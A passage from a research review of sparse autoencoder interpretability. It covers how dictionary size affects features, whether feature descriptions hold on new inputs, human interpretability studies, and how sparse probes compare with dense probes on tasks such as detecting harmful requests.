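The third is the most surprising. If a general feature disappears through splitting or absorption, it should return once the dictionary is large enough. Peng and colleagues followed a feature for text beginning with "a" and measured how often it was active on text with particular first two letters:

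| Dictionary size | "ab" | "ap" | "as" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 512 | 96% | 88% | 99% |
| 2,048 | 24% | 34% | 39% |
| 131,072 | 95% | 93% | 98% |

In the middle row, separate features for "ab", "ap" and "as" had absorbed part of the "a" direction. The largest dictionary contained both the general feature and the specific ones. The dip disappeared when Peng and colleagues allowed the smaller dictionaries as many active features as the largest, so the tight limit on active features apparently contributed more to the dip than dictionary size did.

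### How far the results conflict

Much of the conflict comes from measuring different sets of features. The 73% of a 4,096-feature dictionary found in all the larger ones amounts to about 3,000 features. These are only about 2% of a 131,072-feature dictionary, so they could all be real even if most of the large dictionary changed with the random seed. Paulo and Belrose found that the fraction of features shared between seeds falls as dictionaries grow, but the number shared could still rise.

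A feature's frequency also explains a good deal about whether dictionaries find it. Common features were more likely to persist in Peng and colleagues' dictionaries and to recur in Gerasimov and colleagues', and they were nearly the only ones that Korznikov and colleagues' autoencoders recovered. But Paulo and Belrose found quite a few frequently active features that did not recur.

The matching rule probably matters less than one might think. All these comparisons use a threshold of 0.7, and Gerasimov and colleagues got almost the same matches with or without one-to-one pairing. Paulo and Belrose also required the encoders to agree, a stricter test that may explain some of the gap between their 42% and the later average of 75%. The kind of autoencoder clearly matters. In GPT-2, 81% of features were stable with the original ReLU design, compared with 52% for top-k at a similar sparsity, but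 the ReLU autoencoder also reconstructed less of the activations.

The difference between models is harder to judge. A vector for a whole text may mostly represent topics, such as jazz or potatoes, but a layer of a language model also has to represent punctuation and pieces of words. Gerasimov and colleagues found much of the instability there, so embedding models could be an easier case. Peng and colleagues suggest testing the activations inside language models next.

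Researchers disagree about whether the compounds are the features in large dictionaries or those in small ones. Leask and colleagues broke features in a large dictionary down into those of a small one. Peng and colleagues broke a small dictionary's features down into those of a larger one, and described its "transform" feature as a mixture that included the word itself, electrical transformers, and the *Transformers* films and toys. The arithmetic works in both directions, so it can't show which set is basic. But Leask and colleagues' dictionaries averaged about 35 to 44 active features at every size, while Peng and colleagues raised the number from 32 to 128 as theirs grew. If a tight limit on active features causes compounds, this difference could explain the opposite results. However, both studies of seeds found that runs agreed less when more features were active.

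On this evidence, the common features of a trained network are mostly found in the network. For rarer features, the network seems to determine a region of activation space, while the dictionary's random seed strongly influences which directions it learns within that region. Absorption is a further problem because it can keep an otherwise real feature from activating on some inputs where it should.

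### Choosing a size by description length

If size affects the features so much, it would help to have a principled way of choosing it. One proposal is to treat a dictionary as a code for sending activations to someone else, and to choose the size that needs the fewest bits in total. The sender pays for

dictionary + names of active features + their strengths + corrections for reconstruction error

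A larger dictionary usually reduces the corrections, but it takes more bits to send the dictionary and to name the active features. In a simple code, naming one of 16,384 features takes 14 bits and naming one of 32,768 takes 15. With 64 active features, doubling the dictionary therefore adds 64 bits per token, which must be offset by smaller errors or fewer active features. Counting bits this way rules out a dictionary with a separate entry for every example, because sending it would take as many bits as sending the data.

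In the coloured shapes example, which dictionary gives the shorter description still depends on the code. Assume that all strengths equal 1, so they need not be sent. Naming one compound out of nine takes log₂ 9, or 3.2 bits, while naming any two of the six basic features takes log₂ 15, or 3.9 bits. If each direction takes 48 bits to send, the three extra compounds take 144 bits, which the saving of 0.7 bits per picture offsets after about 200 pictures. The basic features therefore give the shorter total description only for collections smaller than that. But with a code based on the fact that every picture has exactly one colour and one shape, the basic features would also take only 3.2 bits per picture, and their total description would be shorter for a collection of any size.

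Description length therefore makes the choice less arbitrary, because it penalizes dictionary entries and the ordinary loss does not. But someone still has to choose the code, the precision of the numbers and the amount of data. Its results may also conflict with people's judgments of which features make sense, as happened with Bricken and colleagues' measure of total information.

Zhang and Wang (2026), in *Rethinking SAE Evaluation*, look for signs that a dictionary has too few or too many features. Too few should leave concepts out or mix them together, and too many should produce duplicates or features that are never active. In the hundreds of dictionaries they tested, the features that contributed most to the total strength were both harder to interpret and more often duplicated, so a dictionary can look too small and too large at once. Zhang and Wang also define the right number of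 features relative to a set of concepts at a stated level of detail, which a person has to choose.

Peng and colleagues use "description length" more narrowly, to mean the largest number of features active on any one input. If their theory is right, dictionary size would matter less, because a large enough dictionary should contain both "Music" and "John Coltrane". Researchers would still have to set the right number of active features without knowing the true value.

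## Do the descriptions of features hold on new inputs?

A feature that reappears in every dictionary can still have the wrong description. Descriptions are based on passages where a feature is active, often strongly active, and a pattern in those passages may not hold in other text. Researchers found this problem with neurons before sparse autoencoders became popular.

### One neuron with three meanings

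In *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021) ran several large collections of sentences through BERT, a language model from Google, and looked at which sentences activated each neuron most. For neuron 221, the top sentences from Quora were questions about what particular songs meant. The top sentences from Wikipedia described events on particular dates, such as a pilot ramming a German bomber in 1940, and those from novels were about people taking things out of pockets and briefcases. Someone who used only one of these collections would have written a clear description that failed on the other two.

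Neuron 221 was not unusual, since neurons had an average of 2.5 different patterns across four collections. Two people looked at sets of ten sentences without knowing whether they were top examples or random ones. Both saw a pattern in 80% of the sets for neurons, compared with 14% of the random sets. But they also saw patterns in 82% of the sets for randomly chosen directions, which there was no particular reason to expect BERT to use.

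Bolukbasi and colleagues attribute this to how BERT arranges sentences in activation space. Similar sentences get similar activations, so the sentences farthest along almost any direction are likely to have something in common. Each collection also occupies its own region of the space, so the group of sentences at the far end of a direction changes from one collection to the next.

Dictionary features have a milder version of the problem. Paulo and Belrose (2026), in *Evaluating SAE Interpretability Without Explanations*, gave a language model five passages that activated the same feature, four very strongly and one very weakly. The model picked out the weak one 51% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing. This helps explain why descriptions based on the passages that activate a feature most strongly often don't fit those that activate it weakly.

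### Precision and sensitivity

Suppose a feature described as "Arabic text" is active on 1,000 tokens in a collection, and 900 of those tokens are Arabic. Its precision, the share of the tokens activating it that fit the description, is 90%. If the collection contains 9,000 Arabic tokens, its sensitivity, the share of fitting tokens on which it is active, is only 10%. A researcher who checks only the tokens on which the feature is active will find the 100 that aren't Arabic but won't see the 8,100 Arabic tokens on which it is inactive.

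The usual automatic scores can also fail to reflect these misses. They typically compare active examples with randomly chosen inactive ones, and in this example only 0.8% of the inactive tokens are Arabic. A judge who predicted "active" for Arabic and "inactive" for everything else would correctly classify about 90% of the active tokens and 99% of the inactive ones. The description would score about 95%, even though the feature is inactive on nine-tenths of the Arabic tokens.

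Low sensitivity can have two causes. The feature may respond to something narrower than its description says, such as Arabic religious writing, and a better description would solve the problem. But if the 8,100 tokens it missed are just like the 900 it caught, the feature itself is unreliable, and changing the description won't help.

Some researchers swap the terms. According to Zhang and Wang, Gao and colleagues treat the description as the prediction and the feature's activity as the right answer. The Arabic description would then have a precision of 10% and a recall (another word for sensitivity) of 90%.

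### How often features miss

In *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*, Tian, Tian and Hu (2025) tested the detectors without using descriptions. They showed a language model 15 passages that activated a feature, asked it to write 10 more like them, and measured how many of the new passages activated the feature.

Most features in a dictionary of about a million for Gemma 2 2B did well on new passages. But of the 1,347 features that scored at least 0.9 on a standard interpretability test, 82 were active on half of the new passages or fewer, including 23 that were active on a fifth or fewer.

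The failures came mostly from the detectors rather than from bad imitations by the language model. People compared new passages that had failed to activate a feature with the feature's real examples, and rated 79% of the failed passages "indistinguishable" from the real ones. They gave the same rating to 83% of further real examples, without knowing that these were real. One known cause of detector failure is absorption, as when a "starts with S" feature stays inactive on "short".

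Average sensitivity was 0.92 to 0.94 in dictionaries of about 65,000 features and 0.85 to 0.87 in those of about a million. These averages exclude features that were active fewer than 15 times in 2 million tokens and features that often stopped responding when Tian and colleagues shortened the passage. In the million-feature dictionaries, these exclusions removed up to 79% of the features, including all the rarest.

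*Active Budget Can Kill Sensitivity* (Huang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) tested whether less common features stayed active when text was paraphrased. It used top-k autoencoders, which keep only the k highest readings. Suppose k is 2 and three features have readings of 0.90, 0.61 and 0.60. If a paraphrase lowers the second reading by 0.02, the third feature replaces it, although the network's activation has hardly changed. Features just above the cutoff dropped out 94.1% of the time after a paraphrase, compared with 0.6% for those far above it.

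In GPT-2, features active at least half the time nearly always survived a paraphrase. Features active between 0.5% and 5% of the time survived 65% of the time in a small dictionary and 58.5% in a larger one with a higher k. Huang and colleagues then varied dictionary size and k separately. Raising k from 32 to 128 lowered the survival rate of these rarer features from 64.5% to 49.7%, while changing the size made almost no difference. The higher k also improved reconstruction, so tuning a dictionary for accurate reconstruction may make its rarer features less reliable.

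Huang and colleagues acknowledge that some of these losses are legitimate, since a feature for a particular word should become inactive when a paraphrase removes that word. They also found a partial remedy in training the autoencoder to keep features in a similar order before and after a paraphrase, which raised the survival rate of the rarer features by about nine percentage points.

Tian and colleagues found nearly the opposite about the cause. In their results, larger dictionaries had less sensitive features, and allowing more active features made features more sensitive. The choice of passages may explain some of this conflict. Tian and colleagues mostly used passages where a feature was strongly active, and so probably well above any cutoff, while Huang and colleagues also counted passages where it was barely active.

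### Descriptions that are too broad

Other errors come from the wording of the description. Neuronpedia, a website that publishes feature descriptions for many open models, described one feature as responding to web development instructions. According to *SAEExplainer* (2026), text written to fit this description did not activate the feature, which responded instead to code in the programming language Dart. Neuronpedia described another feature as responding to third-person singular verbs, but it responded to the word "Hates" in film titles. "Hates" is a third-person singular verb, so the description fitted the examples but was almost useless for predicting new ones. *SAEExplainer* uses these cases to illustrate the advantages of its own rival method for writing descriptions, so they don't show how common such errors are.

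Similarly, Tian and colleagues found in early experiments that when they gave the language model a feature's automatic description along with its examples, the passages it wrote were less likely to activate the feature. This was apparently because some descriptions were too general.

A more consequential mistake is to say that a feature represents an ability when it responds to words that accompany the ability. Researchers have looked for "reasoning features" by comparing step-by-step reasoning with text without reasoning and selecting the features whose activity differs most. But step-by-step reasoning contains many words like "wait" and "therefore". Ma, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?*, inserted a few of the words most associated with each feature into text without reasoning. Across 22 combinations of model, layer and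 dataset, this activated between 45% and 90% of the supposed reasoning features.

The remaining features failed other tests. A language model wrote text that activated them without containing any reasoning, and it reworded real reasoning so that it no longer activated them. Ma and colleagues found no feature that met all their criteria.

They suggest that the sparsity penalty favours such cue words. Suppose reasoning text always adds a "wait" direction at strength 1 to the activation, along with a more varied component spread over 100 other directions at strength 0.1 each. The two components are equally large, since √(100 × 0.1²) = 1. An autoencoder that penalises the sum of strengths with weight λ subtracts λ/2 from each strength and sets any negative result to zero. With λ = 0.3, "wait" keeps a strength of 0.85 and the other 100 directions are set to zero.

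This calculation assumes a dictionary whose directions are all at right angles, and Ma and colleagues offer it as motivation for their experiments, not as a model of full training. Their criteria are also strict, because a feature must ignore wording entirely. A network might well represent reasoning with many features that each respond partly to words. Still, a feature that perfectly detects the word "wait" is misdescribed as a reasoning feature, and that description would mislead anyone who used it to monitor how a model thinks.

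One can also test a description by removing what it describes from the text. *Building Auditable AI Text Detectors with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) reports an experiment in which Google's Gemini rewrote documents to weaken one feature at a time. For a feature described as introductory phrases and transitional clauses, the rewrites reduced its activation by 9% on average and changed the other active features by 26%. The rewrites worked better for a feature described as full stops at the ends of sentences, reducing its activation by 35% and changing the others by 11%. Full stops are hard to avoid in ordinary prose, so some of the remaining activation may be due to the difficulty of the rewriting task.

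*Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations* (Klotz, Dantas and colleagues, 2026) used a similar test on pictures, changing labelled attributes and checking whether the matching features changed selectively and in the expected direction. Larger dictionaries sometimes did worse.

### One description for many features

A description can be accurate and still fail to identify a feature. McCann (2026), in *Descriptive Collision in Sparse Autoencoder Auto-Interpretability*, analysed expert-written descriptions of 722 features from two language models. Only 235 of the descriptions were different, and 82.1% of the features shared a description with at least one other feature. The description "plural nouns" appeared 101 times.

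McCann measures the remaining uncertainty in bits. If n features share a description, someone who knows only the description needs log₂ n more bits to identify the right one. For "plural nouns", that is 6.7 bits. The average over all 722 features is 2.85 bits, which is equivalent to choosing among about seven equally likely features.

These figures probably overstate the problem for a typical dictionary. The collection combines features from two models and many layers. A model may carry the same information about plural nouns through several layers, and each layer's dictionary would then have its own feature for it. Many of the 722 features also concern closely related points of grammar. But the experts' notes show that some features with the same description differed. One "plural nouns" feature was active in algebra, another in scientific writing, and another in several languages.

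Ordinary scores can't detect this, because "plural nouns" may predict each of the 101 features quite well. McCann proposes comparing a feature with others that are active on similar text. A judge would receive one passage that activates only the first feature and one that activates only the second, and use the first feature's description to pick the passage that activates it. A description that fits both features equally well would score about 50%.

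### Changing one word

Li, Srinivas and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Adversarial Robustness of Concept Representations in Sparse Autoencoders*, found that small changes to a text often change many of its active features, even when its meaning stays almost the same and its features should mostly do so too. In five combinations of model and dictionary, replacing one word with a synonym left between 66% and 73% of the most active features in place. When they chose the replacement to cause as much disruption as possible, only about 20–30% remained in one Gemma model. A single replacement could also nearly double the overlap with the features of an unrelated text.

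The model's own activations kept the relevant information. Probes, simple classifiers trained on activations, could still identify harmful requests and favourable film reviews. After the disruptive changes, their miss rate rose by at most 4.5 percentage points. The model's summaries of the original and altered texts did sometimes differ. But someone who relied on the list of active features would have seen a large change, even though the probes' results barely changed.

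The synonym results are less worrying than they first appear. The texts had at most about 30 tokens, so replacing one word changed a noticeable part of each. Li and colleagues also tracked a few individual features, chosen because they were especially strong or weak on a text, and no synonym switched any of them on or off. This fits Huang and colleagues' finding that features near the cutoff switch on and off while strong ones stay on.

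Dictionary features are vulnerable to adversarial examples, much as image classifiers are. Li and colleagues could usually deactivate even a strong feature by deliberately changing one token, with a success rate of about 90% in one model. This also worked on features with clear, consistent descriptions on Neuronpedia.

### Experiments with people

For many features, people can recognise what the activating passages have in common even without a description. In another test by Paulo and Belrose, a person saw four passages that activated a feature and one that didn't, and had to find the odd one out. Across 105 features, people were right 64% of the time, or 78% when the four passages came from the strongest activations, compared with 20% for guessing. They scored over 80% on a third of the features and below 30% on about one in seven. The two researchers did the judging themselves, so people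 with less experience might do worse.

In *Choosing the right basis for interpretability* (2024), Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues ran a much larger comparison of neurons and dictionary directions in two image classifiers, ResNet50 and VGG16. They recruited 481 people and analysed results from the 392 who passed their checks. Each person completed 40 trials with either neurons or dictionary directions. In each trial, they saw nine pictures that strongly activated one unit and nine contrasting pictures, then chose which of two new pictures belonged with the first group.

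In the first experiment, people could sometimes succeed by elimination. If all the contrasting pictures were of monkeys, for example, they could reject a new picture of a monkey without knowing what the unit detected. The other two experiments therefore used contrasting pictures from similar categories.

| Classifier and contrasting pictures | Correct with neurons | Correct with dictionary directions |
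|---|---|---|
| ResNet50, any category | 78.8% | 83.5% |
| ResNet50, similar categories | 76.2% | 85.1% |
| VGG16, similar categories | 77.1% | 81.5% |

Dictionary directions were easier to understand than neurons in all three experiments, and participants scored 4.4 to 8.9 percentage points higher on them. This is good evidence because many people took part and none had a stake in the result. But the advantage is modest, and participants scored far better on neurons than the 50% expected from guessing.

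The experiments also don't test sparse autoencoders. Colin and colleagues took the 300 pictures that most activated a neuron and used an older method, non-negative matrix factorization, to find ten directions in the layer's activations for those pictures. They then tested the direction that was most often the strongest of the ten. That direction could easily be clearer than the neuron because it captured only one of several things the neuron responded to. Since the pictures for both neurons and directions came from the strongest activations, the experiments measure how coherent the top examples are, not how often a unit stays inactive when its pattern is present.

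The same group later found in *Capability ≠ Interpretability* (Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues, 2026) that the two-picture test was easier than it seemed. When they replaced the strongly activating pictures with ones that revealed almost nothing about the neuron, people still chose correctly 60.0% of the time for ResNet50.

They therefore designed two new tasks and used them on sparse autoencoder features from six vision transformers, a newer kind of image network. People first studied nine pictures that activated a feature, with heatmaps showing where in each picture it was active. In one task, they then clicked on the place in a new picture where they expected the feature to be active. In the other, they described the feature in their own words and rated their confidence. The analysis covers about 13,400 responses from 377 people.

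Two of the networks, ViT-B and ViT-S, were trained on images with category labels. The other four were foundation models, trained on broad collections of images for general use.

| Network | Clicking score (chance is 50) | Agreement between people's descriptions | Confidence, from 1 to 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B | 86.0 | 0.519 | 3.61 |
| ViT-S | 80.3 | 0.493 | 3.43 |
| CLIP | 79.7 | 0.440 | 3.51 |
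| DINOv3 | 79.6 | 0.458 | 3.41 |
| SigLIP | 71.4 | 0.443 | 3.38 |
| DINOv2 | 71.0 | 0.433 | 3.68 |

People were most confident about DINOv2, even though they clicked least accurately for that network and agreed least about how to describe its features. People's confidence that they understand a feature is evidently a poor guide to whether they do.

The clicking score did not correlate significantly with how well the networks classified images (−0.48), divided scenes into objects and regions (−0.54) or grouped parts of the same object (0.12). Colin and colleagues conclude that interpretability and capability are largely independent. But with only six networks, a correlation must be larger than about 0.8 to be significant, so the study could easily have missed a real trade-off. The results better support the narrower claim that more capable networks don't automatically have clearer features.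 The clicking score did correlate strongly (0.91) with how concentrated a feature's activity was in one part of the image.

### The detector or the description?

In *DECODE*, Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) tried to find out which of the two is usually at fault. They asked three interpretability researchers to diagnose all 16,384 features in a dictionary for Gemma 2 9B. The researchers saw passages that activated each feature and descriptions from three language models. Each researcher gave a final diagnosis to about 90 or 100 features by hand, and a classifier extended those judgments to the rest.

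The descriptions explained 45–51% of the features well. Another 43–46% of the features were active on passages in which the researchers saw no pattern. The descriptions missed a pattern visible in the passages in only 5–9% of cases.

The exact percentages are not very reliable because the classifier often disagreed with a more careful set of labels, but the hand-made diagnoses support the same conclusion. They include 61 features with no visible pattern and 20 with a pattern that the descriptions missed. These features weren't a random sample, and some of the 61 may follow a pattern that people failed to recognise, such as an effect on the model's next word. Using only automatic scores, Kim and colleagues' system classified 58% of the features without a visible pattern as well explained.

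The researchers also found features with arbitrary exceptions. One responded to words beginning with "sta", such as "station" and "Stanford", but not to "state", which had its own feature. Each description looked accurate until someone compared the two features.

Features therefore fail in the same two ways as the earlier systems. A feature that misses "state" stays inactive on a case it should detect, much as the letter reader took an R for a P when the pen skipped. The supposed reasoning features respond to something other than what their names suggest, like the leaky scores in concept bottleneck models. Poor descriptions are the easier problem, since someone can rewrite them without changing the dictionary. Unreliable detectors require a better dictionary, and the evidence suggests that they are the larger problem, especially among rarer features.

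## Do classifiers built on dictionary features work better?

The old hand-built classifiers used a short list of meaningful elements. Their closest modern counterpart is a classifier that uses a few dictionary features and ignores the rest of a network's activation. Researchers expected these classifiers to work well on unfamiliar inputs, but in large tests they have usually done somewhat worse than classifiers that use the whole activation. There is less agreement about what this implies for sparse autoencoders.

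### Sparse and dense probes

A dense probe gives a weight to every number in an activation x. The simplest kind, logistic regression, estimates the probability that a text has some property:

p = S(w · x + b)

Here w is the list of learned weights, b is a constant, and S converts any number to a value between 0 and 1. In Gemma 2 9B, the model used in most of these studies, x contains 3,584 numbers.

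A sparse probe first runs x through a sparse autoencoder and then gives weights to only k of the feature strengths:

p = S(w₁f₁ + … + wₖfₖ + b)

To choose the k features, researchers usually compare each feature's average strength on examples that have the property with its average on examples that don't, and keep the features with the largest differences in either direction. Suppose the property is that a request is harmful. A feature for explosives averages 0.9 on harmful requests and 0.1 on harmless ones, a feature for question marks averages 0.1 and 0.6, and a feature for French averages 0.2 on both. The differences are 0.8, −0.5 and 0, so a probe with k = 2 would use the features for explosives and question marks.

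In 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind distinguished three kinds of pattern that a probe can learn. Noise is specific to the training examples, and enough data gets rid of it. The true signal holds for data from any source. A spurious correlation holds only for data from the same source as the training examples. For example, a probe that treats question marks as a sign of harmlessness will fail when someone phrases a harmful request as a question.

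The researchers expected sparse probes to rely on the true signal. Harmful intent seemed likely to be a simple combination of a few concepts, such as danger and violence, and a good dictionary should have features for these. A probe limited to a few features would have to use them, whereas a dense probe has thousands of weights that can fit weak accidental correlations.

### Detecting harmful requests

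Smith and colleagues tested this on requests to the chat version of Gemma 2 9B. Their training examples combined harmful requests from the HarmBench dataset with ordinary ones from the Alpaca dataset. They added jailbreaks (text meant to get around a model's safety training) to some of the harmful requests. They also made some requests harmless without removing the alarming words, for example by asking only how many words the text contained.

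The out-of-distribution test used different collections, including harmless requests that models often refuse by mistake. It also used jailbreaks absent from training and new harmless tasks, such as repeating the text in capitals. The training set had 4,046 examples and this test had 3,850.

The dense probe had an AUC of 1.0 on held-out familiar examples and 0.999 on unfamiliar ones. Probes with a single feature could not fit even the training examples. Sparse probes with about 20 features were nearly perfect on familiar examples but distinctly worse on unfamiliar ones, the opposite of what the researchers had predicted. Training the dictionaries further on conversations closed only about half the gap.

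Another of their experiments helps to separate the effect of sparsity from the quality of the dictionary. They trained a probe on the autoencoder's reconstruction of the activations, with no limit on how many features contributed. Compared with a probe on the original activations, its AUC was 0.002 lower on familiar examples and 0.048 lower on unfamiliar ones. So the reconstruction error contained information about harmful intent, and losing that information hurt the probe mainly on unfamiliar examples.

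Smith and colleagues were unsure why the sparse probes failed, but suspected a mixture of three causes. Harmful intent may not be a simple combination of a few concepts, even in a perfect dictionary. The dictionary may lack some of the right features or represent them badly. It may also represent spurious patterns as clearly as meaningful ones, in which case limiting a probe to a few features would not favor the meaningful ones.

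The features did help the team find a flaw in the data. An early sparse probe relied on a feature for question marks, which led the team to realise that only the harmless collection contained questions. They removed this and similar differences before the final tests. That probably helped the dense probe too, so the comparison somewhat understates what the features contributed. The negative results were still among the team's reasons for giving sparse autoencoders a lower priority.

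### A test on 113 datasets

Because a single task can be unrepresentative, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) collected 113 tasks for *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* Each was a yes-or-no question about a text, such as whether a headline ran on the front page, whether a name belonged to a basketball player, or whether one sentence followed logically from another. The researchers used Gemma 2 9B for the main results and repeated the most important tests on Llama 3.1 8B.

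Their sparse probes used 16 or 128 features from dictionaries of about 16,000, 131,000 or a million. They compared these probes with five methods that use raw activations: logistic regression, logistic regression on simplified data, a method that copies the labels of the most similar examples, a set of decision trees, and a small neural network.

With this many methods, some sparse probe will win on some dataset by luck. Kantamneni and colleagues therefore measured how much a practitioner would gain from having sparse probes available. For each dataset, they picked the method with the best score on held-back validation data and recorded its AUC on separate test data, first choosing from only the five ordinary methods and then with the sparse probes added. When training data was plentiful and balanced, a sparse probe had the best validation score on 14 of the 113 datasets, but adding sparse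 probes slightly lowered the average test AUC.

This was not surprising, since a dense probe has little need of help when data is plentiful. The more interesting tests made the problem harder:

- For scarce data, they varied the number of training examples from 2 to 1,024.
- For imbalance, they varied the share of positive examples from 5% to 95%.
- For label noise, they gave up to half the training examples the wrong label. This also spoils the validation data, so they compared one sparse probe directly with logistic regression.
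- For a shift in the inputs, they tested on eight datasets altered after training, for example by translating the text or replacing historical figures with cartoon characters.

Sparse probes brought no meaningful average improvement in the first three conditions, and they often generalised worse than logistic regression in the fourth.

One of the altered tasks was to say whether an English sentence contained the phrase "living room". A single feature, which a language model had described as "mentions of living rooms", did this with an AUC of 0.99. When the researchers translated the sentences into French, its AUC fell to 0.64. The feature was less active on the phrase in all 15 other languages they tried than in English, and it was not active at all in French. Some features are broader, such as Claude's Golden Gate Bridge feature, which responds to several languages, but a user could not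 tell from the description "mentions of living rooms" whether this feature was narrow or broad.

The researchers also tested whether irrelevant features caused the losses on shifted inputs. A language model ranked the eight features in each probe by how relevant their descriptions were, and the researchers dropped the lowest-ranked ones. On two of three tasks, keeping only the top feature raised the AUC on shifted inputs, by 0.024 and 0.052. These gains were small compared with the losses, so most of the drop came from features that were relevant but unreliable.

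Sparse probes did better on the mislabelled sentences in a well-known collection of sentences labelled as grammatical or ungrammatical. One feature responded to ungrammatical text, and many of the sentences where its classification differed from the label turned out to be ungrammatical. By the majority vote of three language models, about 25% of the labels were wrong. On the sentences with wrong labels, the single feature was more accurate than a probe with 128 features, which was more accurate than the dense probe. The dense probe had evidently learned some of the labellers' mistakes. Researchers had hoped sparse probes would have this advantage, but it seems to be rare. On the whole collection, the three classifiers were about equally accurate, and a careful researcher could also have found the mislabelled sentences using the dense probe.

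Anthropic's earlier, more favourable result may have depended on a weak baseline. Most probes use only the activation at the last token, but Anthropic's researchers took each feature's highest activation anywhere in the text and found that sparse probes slightly outperformed dense ones on their dataset. When Kantamneni and colleagues tried this on 60 datasets, the share on which sparse probes did better rose from 2.2% to 19.6%. When they then let the dense probes learn which tokens to attend to, the share fell to 8.7%. They also compared eight sparse autoencoder designs, and any improvement from the newer ones was too small to distinguish from chance.

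### Detecting and steering 500 concepts

*AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) tested both detection and steering. It used 500 concepts taken from the published descriptions of features in two Gemma 2 models. For each concept, a language model wrote texts that contained it and others that didn't, including some that used a related word in a different sense. Each concept had 144 training examples and about 72 for testing detection.

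To test steering, they had the model answer ordinary requests while they pushed it towards the concept. Another language model gave each answer 0, 1 or 2 for including the concept (C), following the request (I) and being fluent (F). The overall score was

3 / (1/C + 1/I + 1/F)

which counts as zero if any of the three is zero. A method therefore gets no credit for an answer that mentions the Golden Gate Bridge in every line but ignores the request.

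| Method | Detection (AUC) | Steering (0 to 2) |
|---|---|---|
| Asking a language model in words | 0.929 | 0.894 |
| LoRA, a cheap form of further training | not tested | 0.615 |
| Difference between average activations | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| Dense probe | 0.940 | 0.098 |
| Counting words | 0.914 | not tested |
| The feature whose description supplied the concept | 0.695 | 0.165 |
| The feature that best fitted the training examples | 0.917 | 0.157 |

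The last two rows suggest that bad descriptions caused much of the poor detection. Using labelled examples instead of descriptions to pick a feature raised the AUC from 0.695 to 0.917. Wu and colleagues accept that the automatic descriptions were partly at fault, since they tend to focus on particular words. But 0.917 isn't strong evidence that the dictionary contained the right concepts, because counting words did almost as well, and random dictionaries matched trained ones in a similar test by Korznikov and colleagues.

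A method can also detect a concept well but be poor at steering the model to produce it. The dense probe was among the best methods for detection and among the worst for steering. Choosing features with labelled examples greatly improved detection but did not improve steering at all.

Jørgensen and Hansen (*Steering LLMs?*, 2026) argue that the steering test was unfair to sparse autoencoders. They matched features to tags, such as "baseball", that people had put on posts in 11 Stack Exchange forums, and kept up to 50 of the best matches. With these labels and a separate steering strength for each feature, steering came close to the LoRA score on several forums. It still scored below prompting, which is hard to beat because developers train chat models to follow instructions. The result shows that some features steer well when labeled carefully, but it is weaker evidence about typical features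 because the method discards most features. Simple tags like "baseball" also made prompting work better.

### Do more interpretable dictionaries steer better?

If features work because they correspond to meaningful concepts, dictionaries that are easier to interpret should also be better for steering. Wang, Hu and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Does Higher Interpretability Imply Better Utility?* by training 90 dictionaries across three language models, five autoencoder designs and six levels of sparsity. They measured interpretability by how well a language model could predict from a feature's description whether the feature would be active, and they measured steering with the *AxBench* score.

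Kendall's τ between the rankings of dictionaries by interpretability and by steering performance was 0.298. This statistic is the share of pairs that both rankings put in the same order minus the share that they put in opposite orders. Ignoring ties, the more interpretable of two dictionaries was also better for steering about 65% of the time, compared with 50% if interpretability and steering performance were unrelated. The relationship was strongest in the sparsest dictionaries (τ = 0.54) and may disappear in the least sparse ones, though there were only 15 dictionaries at each sparsity level.

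Many features barely affect what a model writes, so Wang and colleagues next selected those that most changed the model's confidence about the next word. This improved steering by 52.5% over the best earlier selection method. Among the selected features, the relationship between interpretability and steering fell to about zero. Both comparisons use averages for whole dictionaries, so interpretability and steering could still be more strongly related across individual features within a dictionary. But a developer who picks a dictionary for its interpretability score shouldn't expect it to be much better for steering a model.

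### What did the probing tests measure?

Neel Nanda, who worked on both the DeepMind study and the one with 113 datasets, debated the results in 2025 with Sam Marks, whose work uses dictionary features to repair classifiers. In the exchange, which Marks reposted, Nanda said the early hopes for sparse autoencoders were that they would reveal concepts nobody had thought to look for, represent each concept crisply, and leave nothing out. The probing tests concerned the last two hopes, and Nanda held that "a complete, crisp decomposition into interpretable concepts should have worked better".

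Marks disagreed, and expected that even a perfect dictionary might not make sparse probes generalise much better than dense ones. He thought the experiments tested a claim about classifiers in general, that they generalise better when they depend on only a few sensible concepts, and he had never found the arguments for that claim strong.

A probe that uses only a few dictionary features can perform much worse than one that uses them all, even if the dictionary is perfect. Suppose harmful intent appears only as a shift of 0.15 standard deviations in each of 500 independent features. A probe that adds up n of them separates harmful from harmless requests by 0.15√n standard deviations. With 16 features, the separation is 0.6 and the AUC is about 0.66. With all 500, the separation is 3.35 and the AUC is about 0.99.

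A commenter on Kantamneni and Engels's post *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing* raised the related objection that the study used the same layer of the model for every task. If the model represented a concept clearly only at another layer, a sparse probe would find no good feature, while a dense probe could still combine many weak signals. Someone replied that this was a fair point but doubted it would make much difference.

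Two of the findings are harder to explain away with Marks's argument. The probe on rebuilt activations could use any number of features, and a complete dictionary would have rebuilt the activations exactly, so the probe's worse performance on unfamiliar requests is direct evidence that the dictionary was incomplete. The "living room" feature also wasn't crisp in the way its description implied, whatever one thinks of sparse rules.

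Nanda's practical argument also still holds. He had changed his mind because of several failed applications and known faults such as absorption, not the harmful-intent study alone. If a dense probe can detect harmful requests and a sparse autoencoder doesn't supply the right features, that counts against using the autoencoder for this task, even if it fails because the model has no single concept of harmful intent.

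Another participant in the discussion proposed testing how well features predict the model's own behaviour, such as whether it will refuse a request. A model's concept of harmful intent might overlap heavily with people's without matching it exactly. A feature for the model's concept would then do slightly worse on people's labels, but might better predict what the model does. None of the probing studies described here tested this.

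### Letting a person choose the features

Marks thinks a fair test would let a person read the features and decide which ones a classifier may use. He and his colleagues had already tried this in *Sparse Feature Circuits* (Marks, Rager and colleagues, 2025), with a method they call SHIFT. They tested it on short professional biographies, where the task was to tell nurses from professors. In their training data, all the nurses were women and all the professors were men, so a classifier could succeed by learning gender alone. Nothing in the data indicated whether it should learn gender or profession.

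They trained a probe on Pythia 70M, a very small language model, and then took these steps:

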